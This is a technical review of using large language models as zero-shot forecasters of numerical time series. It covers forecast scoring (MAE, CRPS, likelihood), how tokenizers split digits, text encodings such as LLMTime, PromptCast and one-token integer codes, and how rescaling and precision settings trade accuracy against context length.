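# Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Forecasters of Numerical Time Series: Text Encoding, Sampling and Computing Cost

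## Forecasting numbers with a model trained on text

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the daily temperature of a city, the monthly sales of a wine, or the hourly load on a power grid. Forecasting it means estimating future values from past ones. Forecasters have long used models built for numbers, from classical statistical models to neural networks trained on the series being forecast. Since 2022, researchers have also tried large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The researchers write the past values as digits, have the model continue the string, and read the continuation back as numbers. Much of the later work builds on LLMTime, the method that Gruver, Finzi and colleagues presented in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023).

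### Forecasts and how to score them

Each observation covers one time step, which may be an hour, a day or a month. The history is the sequence of past observations that the forecaster receives, and the horizon is the number of future time steps to forecast. *PromptCast* (Xue and Salim, 2022) gave language models 15 daily temperatures and asked for the next day's, so the history was 15 steps long and the horizon was one.

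A point forecast gives a single number for each future step. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over the possible values, because a shop that expects to sell 100 units still needs to know how likely it is to sell 130. For a history $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and a horizon $H$, the full target is the conditional distribution $p(x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+H}\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)$. Some methods report quantiles for each step separately, such as the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. Others draw sample paths, each a complete possible continuation of the series. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, point out that separate quantiles leave the dependence between steps unspecified, so they don't show whether high sales in March make high sales in April more likely.

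The usual measure for point forecasts is mean absolute error (MAE), the average of $|x-y|$ over all pairs of forecast $x$ and outcome $y$. Squared error averages $(x-y)^2$ instead, so one miss of 10 counts as much as a hundred misses of 1. A forecaster should report the median of the forecast distribution to minimise expected absolute error, and the mean to minimise expected squared error. The two can differ widely in skewed data.

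*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can make an uninformed forecaster look better than an informed one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process and reported its true mean, an optimist who always answered 5, and a pessimist who always answered 0.05. The statistician had a much lower squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). A forecaster who knew the process equally well but reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86.

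Probabilistic forecasts need a score that reflects the whole distribution, or at least more than its middle. Negative log likelihood is $-\log f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome $y$. Lower scores are better. A density of 0.05 scores about 3.0, and a density of 0.005 scores about 5.3. The score depends only on the density at the outcome, so a forecast gets no credit for putting nearly all its weight just beside it.

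The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for closeness. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if $y\le x$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The second form is easier to work by hand. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to sales of 90, 100 and 110, and the outcome is 110. The average distance from forecast to outcome is (20 + 10 + 0)/3 = 10. Two independent draws differ by 8.89 on average, and half of that is 4.44, so the CRPS is 5.56. A more confident forecaster who gives equal chances to 99, 100 and 101 has the same median and the same absolute error of 10, but a CRPS of 9.56. A bare point forecast of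 100 has no spread to subtract and scores the full 10. Had the outcome been 100, confidence would have paid: 2.22 for the wide forecast, 0.22 for the narrow one and 0 for the point.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the distribution they actually believe (*The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of scoringrules, a software library for grading forecasts). Two proper scores can still rank the same forecasters differently. Gruver and colleagues note that CRPS does not account for correlations between time steps, whereas the likelihood of a complete sequence does. Computing a likelihood requires access to the model's probabilities, which OpenAI's interface to GPT-4 did not provide at the time, so they could report CRPS but not likelihood for that model.

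### Why a text model can continue a series

A language model reads and writes tokens, the pieces into which a fixed procedure called a tokenizer cuts a text. The word "forecasting" might become three tokens, and a number may be one token or several. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text $u_1,\dots,u_n$ is the product of these,

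$$p(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}p(u_j\mid u_1,\dots,u_{j-1}).$$

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the input, and repeats. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. In 2023, windows were small enough that Gruver and colleagues could not fit the whole history of some of the longer series, and using more digits per value left room for fewer past values. Windows have since grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

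This procedure also works for numbers, because digits and commas are in the model's vocabulary and the product rule applies to them digit by digit. Suppose each digit is one token, and a model gives probability 0.8 to a first digit of 2, then 0.5 to a 6 after the 2, then 0.1 to a 7 after the 26. The probability of the digits 267 is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. A model that continues a string of digits therefore already provides a distribution over the next value and, if it keeps going, over the values after that. Forecasting means predicting the future from the past, which has the same form as the task the model was trained on.

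The matching form makes it legitimate to use a language model for forecasting, but does not make the forecasts good. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it has to find the pattern of a particular series in the input string and extend it, which is called in-context learning. To continue 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, the model only has to copy the 1.0. Language models tend to repeat themselves, which is a flaw in prose but useful for a seasonal series. To continue 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, the model has to add 1.4.

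Gruver and colleagues argue that such successes come from a broader preference for simple rules, since infinitely many rules fit any finite run of numbers and a forecaster has to favour some of them. Chen and Wang are more cautious, writing that the fact that a model conditions on a history does not show how it learns from it. The theory that treats in-context learning as a kind of Bayesian updating also relies on assumptions about the examples in the prompt, which may not hold for a single series, because its values depend on each other and often drift.

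### Three families, and two meanings of "zero-shot"

The phrase "language models for time series" covers methods that have little in common beyond the phrase.

| Family | What the training used | What enters the model | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-serialised forecasting | Text; nothing further for forecasting | The series written out as digits | LLMTime |
| Adapted language model | Text for the language model, numerical series for the added layers | Vectors that the added layers compute from the series | Time-LLM, AutoTimes |
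| Time-series foundation model | A large and varied collection of numerical series | Numbers, sorted into bins or grouped into short segments | Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai |

The word "frozen" causes much of the confusion. Developers of adapted models usually leave the language model's own parameters unchanged. *Semantic-Enhanced Time-Series Forecasting via Large Language Models* gives the usual reason, which is that retraining all of them could damage the general abilities that made the model attractive.

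Most research in the area follows this practice, according to the same 2025 paper. But a forecaster built on a frozen language model can still have trained parts. Time-LLM, as *FLAIRR-TS* (2025) describes it, maps segments of the series into a form the language model can process and puts prompt tokens in front, with both the mapping and the tokens learned from numerical data. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) divides methods into fine-tuning and prompting, and such hybrids do not fit clearly into either category.

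Chronos can be mistaken for a model trained on text because it has a standard language-model architecture and predicts tokens. But each token stands for a range of numerical values, and the model's training data are time series. Results from Chronos are therefore not evidence of what a model learns from text. *Time-Prompt* (2025), which presents an adapted model, concedes that forecasters built on language models still lag behind time-series foundation models, and attributes this mainly to the language models' text-centred training.

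"Zero-shot" is also ambiguous. Broadly, it means forecasting a series with no training on that series or its dataset. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates two uses that fit this definition. In the first, developers train some part of the system on one series and then forecast another. In the second, which the paper calls training-free, an off-the-shelf language model receives the history and continues it, with no training for forecasting. Only the second describes LLMTime. Training-free methods still require someone to choose settings, and Gruver and colleagues tuned two rescaling parameters on validation data.

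Chen and Wang treat whether a model was trained on the test data as a separate question. A language model's training text may include a public benchmark even if nobody trained the model to forecast. To rule this out, Yin and colleagues built two new datasets that are not in the training data of any language model they used.

### From PromptCast to LLMTime

Xue and Salim, at the University of New South Wales, posted PromptCast in October 2022. They described it as the first attempt to approach general time-series forecasting through language without changing the model's architecture. They wrote each history as a sentence, added a question about the next value, and extracted the number from the model's reply. They tested ten language models on a dataset of 311,932 such cases, covering city temperatures, electricity use and visits to places. They also reported the missing rate, the share of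 test cases in which the output contained no usable number, which has no counterpart in ordinary forecasting. Roughly 70% of the dataset is training data, and the original benchmark included trained models as well as a zero-shot setting, although later authors, including Yin and colleagues, class PromptCast as training-free.

LLMTime followed in October 2023 and replaced the sentences with only carefully formatted digits and separators. Gruver and colleagues argued that the method did not rely on features of English or any other language. Their central claim was that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, with no training on the target data, forecast about as well as purpose-built models trained on it, or better. On MAE, the method ranked first or second on each group of benchmarks they tried. They also reported that stronger base models, meaning language models after pretraining only, made better forecasts.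 Chat models, which are trained further to act as assistants, tended to do worse than their base versions, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.

Those comparisons tested LLMTime against classical statistical methods, neural networks trained for the task, and PromptCast, but not against any time-series foundation model. By 2026 such models had become the natural comparison. *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) lists half a dozen that forecast unseen series without task-specific training, an ability that was a large part of LLMTime's original appeal.

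Benchmark comparisons are the most direct test of claims about forecasting accuracy. They show how a method performs against specific alternatives, datasets and metrics, but seldom why. When a language model is tested on public data, its training data may have included the answers. Testing it on outcomes that became available only after its training cutoff helps reduce this risk.

Controlled experiments are better at finding causes. A researcher can generate a series from a known rule, or change one feature of the input while keeping the rest fixed, and measure how the error changes. Yin and colleagues, for example, add noise to the history before writing it as digits. But these experiments are less realistic, since a clean synthetic curve may be much easier to forecast than hospital admissions or share prices.

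Tests that supply text alongside the numbers measure a different advantage of language models, the ability to use written information. A forecaster that accepts only numbers cannot use a sentence announcing that a shop will close for a week, so a language model could be the better choice even if it is mediocre at continuing digits. To show that the text improved the forecast, a researcher has to run the same model on the same history without the text.

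Cost calculations and timings show how many tokens and how much computing time and money a given accuracy requires. Cost was a concern from the start. Gruver and colleagues left GPT-3 out of one group of benchmarks because the queries would have been too expensive.

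## How a series becomes a string of tokens

LLMTime needs only a short program to turn a series into text. The program divides the values by a scale factor to keep them short, then rounds each one to a fixed precision, which is the number of decimal digits it keeps. The decimal point then always falls in the same place, so the program can leave it out. It puts commas between time steps and, for some models, spaces between digits. Gruver and colleagues give an example with two decimal digits:

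| Value | At two decimals | Written as | Tokens, with a comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.123 | 0.12 | 1 2 | 3 |
| 1.23 | 1.23 | 1 2 3 | 4 |
| 12.3 | 12.30 | 1 2 3 0 | 5 |
| 123.0 | 123.00 | 1 2 3 0 0 | 6 |

The complete string is "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0". If each digit is one token, the four time steps take 18 tokens, counting a comma after the last value. The comma also marks a number as complete, since 1 2 could otherwise be the start of 1 2 3 0. Each additional decimal place adds one token to every time step, and so does a tenfold increase in the values. To read a forecast back, the program splits the model's output at the commas, removes the spaces, divides by 100 and multiplies by the scale factor, but this cannot recover the third decimal of 0.123.

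At this length, only about 300 observations fitted into the context window when Gruver and colleagues tested on Darts, a benchmark of eight real series. Two of the series were longer than that.

*Time Series Forecasting with LLMs* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this format to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and LLaMA-2, and Yin and colleagues were still using it in December 2025.

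### Why spaces help GPT-3 and hurt LLaMA-2

The spaces are there because of byte-pair encoding, the procedure behind most tokenizers. As Singh and Strouse explain in *Tokenization counts* (2024), it starts from single characters and counts how often each neighbouring pair occurs in a large body of text. It merges the most common pair into a new token, then counts and merges again until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

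This works well for words but badly for numbers, because how often a number appears in text has little to do with its value. In such a vocabulary, 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can move all the splits. Neighbouring values in a series may therefore share no tokens, even if they differ by only 1, which can obscure a steady rise that is obvious in the digits. When writing its forecast, the model may also produce an unusual number token that fits poorly with the format so far, and this can cause errors in the rest of the continuation.

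Spaces solve both problems for GPT-3. Its vocabulary has tokens for a space followed by a single digit, so a number written with spaces, such as "2 6 7", always becomes one token per digit. LLaMA-2's tokenizer already splits every number into digits, so the spaces become extra tokens, which roughly doubles the number of tokens without adding information. The spaced text may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. When Gruver and colleagues tested both formats on a series of Australian wine sales, the spaces improved GPT-3's forecast and made LLaMA-2's worse.

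GPT-4 uses a different tokenizer, the same one as GPT-3.5. Its vocabulary contains every string of one to three digits, and the tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. A space between two digits stays a separate token, as in LLaMA-2, so it is hard to get single-digit tokens with nothing between them. Gruver and colleagues therefore left the spaces out for GPT-4.

They blame GPT-4's weaker forecasts partly on this tokenizer, but their comparison with GPT-3 does not isolate its effect, because GPT-4 is also a chat model and they could not tune its settings by likelihood as they did for GPT-3. The LLaMA-2 chat models forecast worse than their base versions with the same tokenizer, so something other than how digits are split must weaken the forecasts in at least some of these cases.

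Writing digits one by one may lead models to misjudge the period of a series. Tang and colleagues asked chat models to name the period of several seasonal series. For two series with a period of 4, the models kept answering 3. The researchers suspect that the models were picking up cycles in the individual digits instead of the values, but did not test this.

### How current tokenizers split digits

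Developers have mostly given up on arbitrary number tokens, but they have not settled on one replacement.

| How the tokenizer cuts digits | 1234567 becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learned merges, no rule for numbers | Depends on the number | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |
| One digit at a time | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 |
| Groups of three from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Claude Fable 5.1 |
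| Groups of three from the right | 1, 234, 567 | Arcee Trinity Large |

Much of this comes from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), which catalogued fourteen tokenizers. *Benford's Curse* (2025) adds Mistral 7B to the models that use single digits. A model family can change its rule between versions, so the family name alone is not enough to tell how a model splits numbers. Llama 2 split them into single digits, but Llama 3 does not. Phi-3 also used single digits, while Phi-4 groups up to three, according to *LLM-as-Jev* (2026). *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

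The evidence on how Anthropic's Claude models split numbers is indirect, because the company's token-counting service returns an estimated total but not the boundaries between tokens. In September 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) added a 40-digit number to a short phrase one digit at a time and recorded the total. The total rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on, which is consistent with groups of three from the left. Both models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, also seem to use a separate token for a space before a number. If so, LLMTime's spaces would be as wasteful for Claude as they were for LLaMA-2.

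Grouping digits lets short values take fewer tokens. A three-digit value and its comma take two tokens in GPT-4o and four in Qwen 3. Grouping also keeps the token count the same for some numbers of different lengths. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 9, 10, 99 and 100 take one token each in Llama 3, but one, two, two and three tokens respectively in Qwen.

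When digits are grouped in threes from the left, the value a token stands for changes once a number has more than three digits. The token 123 stands for 123 in 123, but for 1,230 in 1234 and 12,300 in 12345. Grouping from the right avoids this because the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives this as its reason for grouping from the right. The direction makes no difference for a forecaster who rescales values to three digits or fewer.

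### How much the splitting matters

The clearest evidence that digit grouping affects a model's accuracy comes from arithmetic. Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 on 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight worked examples. When they wrote the numbers without commas, the tokenizer grouped the digits from the left and the model got 75.6% of the answers right. When they added commas, as in 8,302,080, the tokenizer grouped the digits from the right and accuracy rose to 97.8%. For GPT-4, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

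Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same positions, which suggests that the gain did not come from the familiarity of commas in written numbers. Adding extra tokens without changing the groups did not help, which rules out additional computation as the explanation. When the sum had more digits than either number being added, accuracy with digits grouped from the left fell to 8.25%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong.

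That is strong evidence that grouping affects how a model calculates, but the effect on forecasts is probably smaller. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, whereas a forecast with a wrong fourth digit is off by less than 1%, far below the usual uncertainty about next month's sales. Gruver and colleagues similarly observe that many time series do not require precise arithmetic.

Other tasks give mixed results. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found the same broad patterns in Qwen3, which reads numbers mostly digit by digit, and Olmo3, which reads them mainly in groups of three digits. But the encoding mattered a good deal in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026), which used language models to process series before a standard outlier detector looked for anomalies.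 It compared three encodings by AUROC, where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. The closest-vocabulary encoding scored up to 10 points below the padding encoding, while the interpolation encoding scored up to about 5 points above padding for most models and about 10 for Phi.

A direct test of how much the splitting of digits affects forecasts would need language models that differ only in their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues have trained and publicly released fourteen such models, with the same architecture, data and starting parameters. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions in five languages, with typing errors and other disturbances, but researchers could also use them to test forecasts.

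Language models often do poorly at classifying the rows of a numerical table, and a popular explanation is the way numbers are split into tokens. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested this explanation in August 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The model was given labelled rows as plain text, with commas between the columns, and asked to label new rows. Garnelo and Czarnecki rounded every value to one, four or eight decimals, because rounding should have helped if long numbers were the obstacle. Accuracy stayed flat, with a correlation of −0.02 between the number of decimals and the score.

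The language model had trouble combining many columns. When Garnelo and Czarnecki compressed or expanded the same data into different numbers of columns, it was the only one of nine methods that got worse as columns were added. The layout was not the cause, because the model found and copied the correct label almost every time when they hid it in one of up to 60 columns.

This result applies only partly to time series. It suggests that long decimals in the input do not stop a recent model from using the numbers. But the only numbers the model had to write were class labels, whereas a forecaster has to write every digit of its forecast. Rounding shortens a number but does not change the tokenizer's rule for splitting it, so the experiment also did not compare single-digit tokens with three-digit ones. The tokenizer could still affect forecasts, though the result makes a large effect somewhat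 less likely.

### Sentences, pairs and dates

In PromptCast's question format, the prompt for a series on wool contains the dataset's name, the past 95 values and a request for the next five. It ends with the start of the answer, "The values for the next 5 time steps will be", which the model completes. The extra words make up only a small share of the prompt when the history is long, because they appear only once.

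Gruver and colleagues tested both PromptCast's format and their own, LLMTime, on GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 70B. LLMTime had clearly better MAE and CRPS across the Darts series. However, their PromptCast runs also lacked LLMTime's rescaling and special treatment of digits, so the comparison does not show whether putting the numbers in a sentence makes forecasts worse.

Tang and colleagues report the opposite effect. They found substantially better forecasts when they rewrote series to resemble ordinary language instead of strings of separated digits. They worked mainly with chat models, which were trained more on questions and instructions than the base models that Gruver and colleagues favoured. That difference may explain the disagreement, but neither group compared the same wording on a base model and its chat version. For now, a result about prompt wording on one kind of model is weak evidence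 about the other.

Another format pairs each value with its position. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to predict values at any chosen positions, including gaps in the middle of a series. Each line contains a position, a comma and a value, so a history of 64, 58 and 49 becomes "0,64", "1,58" and "2,49" on separate lines. The prompt ends with "3," and the model supplies the next value. The line break marks where a number ends, as the comma does in LLMTime.

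Requeima and colleagues compared several layouts on three synthetic curves, using the Mixtral 8×7B model and ten random selections of points. The best results required two separators, one inside each pair and one between pairs. A comma and a line break gave the best balance of accuracy and length. Sorting the pairs by distance from the target worked better than random order or the original sequence. In ordinary forecasting, all the targets come after the history, so sorting by distance just gives chronological order or its reverse.

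Both the positions and the dates take up tokens. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 2014-01-01 into six tokens (201, 4, -, 01, - and 01), which is more than many of the values need. A prompt in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs, may include the date, field names and punctuation at every time step, but a program can then more easily check whether the reply contains the right number of values.

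A prompt for a regular series can include just the first and last dates, since the model can work out the ones in between. This uses fewer tokens than dating every value. In *TOKON*, Yang (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini those two dates, the number of months and a plain list of values, then asked for the next 18 measurements. Yang also asked it to return only the predicted values, because chat models tend to add explanations that a program then has to remove.

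### One token per value

Yang's main proposal was a compact code. In GPT-4o-mini's vocabulary, every integer from 0 to 999 is a single token, while 1023.37 takes four: 102, 3, a decimal point and 37. Yang therefore mapped every value to an integer in this range,

$$v=\min\!\left(999,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \operatorname{round}\!\left(\sigma_T\,\frac{x-m_S}{\sigma_S}+499.5\right)\right)\right),$$

where $m_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the original values and $\sigma_T$ sets how widely the integers spread around the middle. This cuts the number of tokens to between a half and a third. The model also predicts each value in one step instead of assembling it from pieces.

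Yang tested the code on 3,000 series of hourly household electric current, forecasting 6 steps ahead, and on about 2,000 monthly economic series, forecasting 18 steps ahead. Yang ran each test with a plain prompt, a prompt to reason step by step, and a prompt to pay close attention to trends, seasons and arithmetic.

| Data | Prompt | MAE, original values | MAE, one-token integers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
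| Household current | Plain | 3.472 | 3.163 | −8.9% |
| Household current | Step by step | 3.539 | 3.182 | −10.1% |
| Household current | Trends and seasons | 3.588 | 3.109 | −13.4% |
| Monthly economic | Plain | 1,515 | 1,259 | −16.9% |
| Monthly economic | Step by step | 1,437 | 1,260 | −12.3% |
| Monthly economic | Trends and seasons | 1,519 | 1,263 | −16.8% |

The root mean squared error fell by 6% to 28%. The gain is consistent and larger than the differences between the prompts. With the one-token code, the three prompts perform almost identically on the economic data.

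The cause of the gain is less clear. Yang compared against the original values without rescaling them, so better scaling could account for some of the gain. Yang also chose the $\sigma_T$ that gave the lowest forecast error on the first 100 series of each dataset, an advantage the original values did not have. A comparison with digits rescaled as in LLMTime would separate the effect of using one token per value from that of rescaling.

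The code also limits precision and range. With Yang's settings for the economic data, one integer step equals about 10 units of the original series, and every value above roughly 8,755 becomes 999, so the model cannot forecast anything higher, however steep the trend. LLMTime has no such ceiling because the model can always write another digit.

A fixed-width notation is a compromise between the two. *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) rescaled values to integers from 00 to 99, with leading zeros, for small Qwen 2.5 models that read one digit per token. Every value then takes two digit tokens, with the tens digit first. This notation allows only 100 levels. The models were also trained on such series, so the results do not show how well an unmodified model would handle them.

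### Minus signs, missing values and several variables

A minus sign usually takes a token of its own. LLMPred, the zero-shot method in *Univariate to Multivariate* (2025), still keeps the sign. It divides each series by its largest absolute value and keeps up to two decimals. Gruver and colleagues mostly avoided negative numbers with GPT-3 by shifting the series upwards before rescaling it. Requeima and colleagues found that predictions got worse when the values covered a wider range or included negative numbers, which is some evidence in favour of the shift. They attribute this to the additional digits and signs that the model has to get right.

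Real series also have gaps. LLMTime writes each missing value as NaN ("not a number"), so a history with four missing values might read "64, NaN, NaN, 49, NaN, 16, NaN". The usual alternative is interpolation, which estimates missing values from the values around them. A straight line from 64 to 49 would fill the first two with 59 and 54, but the forecaster would then have no way to distinguish these estimates from measurements.

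Gruver and colleagues removed growing shares of the Darts observations and repeated the test with three random seeds. They gave LLaMA-2 70B the series with NaN in the gaps and gave the conventional methods interpolated series. The conventional methods' likelihoods worsened quickly, while LLaMA-2's worsened less. On CRPS, LLaMA-2 was only competitive. The test shows that a language model can handle marked gaps, but not whether NaN is better than interpolation, because the forecaster and the treatment of gaps both differed. Answering that would require giving the same language model both versions.

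Requeima and colleagues write each point as a pair of position and value, so they can leave missing points out instead of marking them. The series above becomes "0,64", "3,49" and "5,16". They compared their method with LLMTime on weather data, using Llama-2 7B for both and 50 observations as the full history. Their method had lower errors, and the difference grew as they removed more of the data. One would expect this if the positions help, but their method also keeps the original scale and the decimal points, so the way it handles gaps may not be the whole explanation.

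Pairing each value with its timestamp also suits observations made at irregular times, such as measurements taken at doctor's visits, because a plain list of values doesn't show whether a week or a year passed between two of them. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) counts such event streams and dated clinical notes among the harder cases for text formats.

Many datasets contain several variables measured at the same time, such as temperature, humidity and wind speed. LLMTime forecasts each variable separately and then puts the results together. This keeps each prompt short, but the temperature forecast cannot use a recent change in wind speed. Putting all the variables into one prompt would make that information available, but the string would be several times as long. Larger context windows have made this practical for more datasets, but a model may not be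 able to use the extra columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that accuracy dropped as tables grew wider, although they tested classification, not forecasting.

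## How scale, precision and step settings change the forecast

The same history can become very different strings, depending on how far the program shifts the values, what it divides them by and how many decimals it keeps. A coarse setting can give two different values the same encoding, while a fine one uses tokens that could have held older observations. The user must also choose how much history to include, how far ahead to forecast and how much time each step covers.

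### Shifting and dividing the values

For GPT-3, Gruver and colleagues replace each value $x$ in the history with

$$x'=\frac{x-b}{a},\qquad b=\min-\beta\,(\max-\min),$$

where min and max are the smallest and largest values in the history. The scale factor $a$ is the $\alpha$-percentile of the shifted values $x-b$, so with $\alpha=0.95$ about 95% of them are no larger than $a$. The user chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Lowering $\alpha$ makes $a$ smaller, so more of the rescaled values exceed 1 and need an extra digit. Raising $\beta$ leaves more room between the past minimum and zero.

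At a precision of $n$ decimals, each written number stands for a bin of width $a/10^n$ in the original units. To convert a forecast back to those units, the program restores the decimal point, multiplies by $a$ and adds $b$.

Take the first ten values of a well-known series, the monthly number of airline passengers from January 1949, in thousands: 112, 118, 132, 129, 121, 135, 148, 148, 136 and 119. The range is 148 − 112 = 36. With $\beta=0.3$, the offset is $b$ = 112 − 0.3 × 36 = 101.2, and the shifted values run from 10.8 to 46.8. Their 95th percentile is 46.8 and their median is 29.3. With two decimals, the program writes the following numbers:

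| Passengers (thousands) | α = 0.95, β = 0.3 | α = 0.5, β = 0.3 | Division only, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 23 | 36 | 75 |
| 118 | 35 | 57 | 79 |
| 132 | 65 | 105 | 89 |
| 129 | 59 | 94 | 87 |
| 121 | 42 | 67 | 81 |
| 135 | 72 | 115 | 91 |
| 148 | 100 | 159 | 100 |
| 148 | 100 | 159 | 100 |
| 136 | 74 | 118 | 91 |
| 119 | 38 | 60 | 80 |
| Bin width | 0.468 | 0.293 | 1.48 |
| Values with a third digit | 2 | 5 | 2 |

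The released code cuts off the remaining decimals instead of rounding, so 118, rescaled to 0.359, becomes 35 rather than 36. Reading 35 back as 0.35 would give 117.6, slightly too low. bsweger's (2024) adapted copy of the code, in *Merge pull request #1 from reichlab/bsweger/labmeeting-organization*, has a setting that adds half a bin to every value on the way back, giving 117.8. It is switched on for GPT-3 and LLaMA-2. The error from writing a value as digits is then at most half a bin, the same as with ordinary rounding.

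The last column of the table shows a variant that the code calls "basic". It skips the shift and only divides by $a$, the $\alpha$-percentile of the absolute values. (Gruver and colleagues use 0.01 as the divisor when a series has only tiny values.) Here $a$ is 148, and the bins are about three times as wide as with the shift. The values 135 and 136 both become 91, so the model receives the same input for both. The variant wastes much of its resolution on the numbers between 0 and 75, which never occur in this history.

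Gruver and colleagues recommend the "basic" variant for a series that swings evenly around zero, in the advice published with their code. In a sine wave between −1 and 1, the values 0.5 and −0.5 still have the same digits as each other after division and differ only in sign. The default shift turns them into about 0.81 and 0.43, which hides the symmetry.

### Room above and below the past values

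The next value in the airline series, for November 1949, was 104, lower than any month before it. With $\beta=0.3$ it rescales to 0.06, which the model can write without a minus sign. With $\beta=0$, the offset equals the past minimum of 112 and $a$ is 36, so 104 becomes −0.22. Any value below the past minimum then needs a minus sign, and the history contains no examples of one. The settings in bsweger's copy allow the model to write a minus sign, so a new low is possible but may be less likely than it should be. GPT-3 ran with $\beta=0$ on Monash, a large public archive of series from many fields.

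A larger $\beta$ protects against this but makes the bins wider. For the airline values with $\alpha=0.95$ and two decimals, the bins are 0.36 wide at $\beta=0$, 0.41 at 0.15, 0.47 at 0.3 and 0.54 at 0.5. These differences are small compared with the month-to-month changes in this series, so a moderate $\beta$ loses little useful detail.

To forecast a new high, the model may have to write an extra digit. By July 1950 the monthly count had reached 170, which becomes 147 with $\alpha=0.95$ and 234 with $\alpha=0.5$. The model can write either number, but it is more likely to go from two digits to three if the number of digits also changes in the history. Gruver and colleagues therefore divide by a percentile of the past values instead of the maximum. This leaves a fraction $1-\alpha$ of those values above 1, and the model can learn from them that the number of digits changes.

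In the airline example, $\alpha=0.95$ does not achieve this. The peak of 148 occurs twice in ten months, so it is also the 95th percentile, and the only three-digit number in the encoded history is 100. With $\alpha=0.5$, the encoded history includes 105, 115, 118 and 159, and the series switches between two and three digits several times. In a series of 100 different values, $\alpha=0.95$ would leave about five above 1. A short history may therefore need a lower $\alpha$ than a long one.

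Gruver and colleagues do not separately test this argument about how the model is likely to behave. One could test it directly by forecasting rising series with several values of $\alpha$ and counting how often the sampled forecasts exceed the old peak.

Another weakness of the formula is that the offset depends on the most extreme values. Suppose a long series with the same typical values contained one typing error, 1,480 instead of 148. The 95th percentile of the unshifted values would barely change, but the range would grow from 36 to 1,368, and $b$ would fall to about −298. Since $a$ is computed from the shifted series, it would rise to roughly 446, and the bins would be nearly ten times as wide. Setting $\beta=0$ or removing the error first would avoid the problem.

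### Precision against history

Adding a third decimal makes every bin ten times narrower. For the ten airline values with $\alpha=0.95$, it also raises the token count from 32 to 42, if each digit and each comma is one token. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 instead raises the count to just 35, but makes the bins only 37% narrower.

Finer bins use more tokens, and whether they improve the forecast depends on the data. The airline counts are whole thousands, so bins of 0.468 already separate all of them. A third decimal would give the model more digits to predict without adding information. For exchange rates that move by a tiny fraction of their value each day, keeping only two decimals might erase most of the changes. *Univariate to Multivariate*, which uses two decimals throughout, lists the loss of subtle variation as a limitation.

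The tokens matter because the history and the forecast share one context window. If the window holds $W$ tokens and each time step takes $c$ of them, the number of past steps $T$ and the horizon $H$ must satisfy

$$T+H\le \frac{W}{c}.$$

LLaMA-2 has a window of 4,096 tokens. With two decimals, a value below 1 takes three tokens (two digits and a comma), so the window holds at most 1,365 steps. With three decimals, it holds at most 1,024. Reserving 192 steps for the forecast leaves up to 1,173 steps of history with two decimals and 832 with three. The actual limits are somewhat lower because every value above 1 takes another token.

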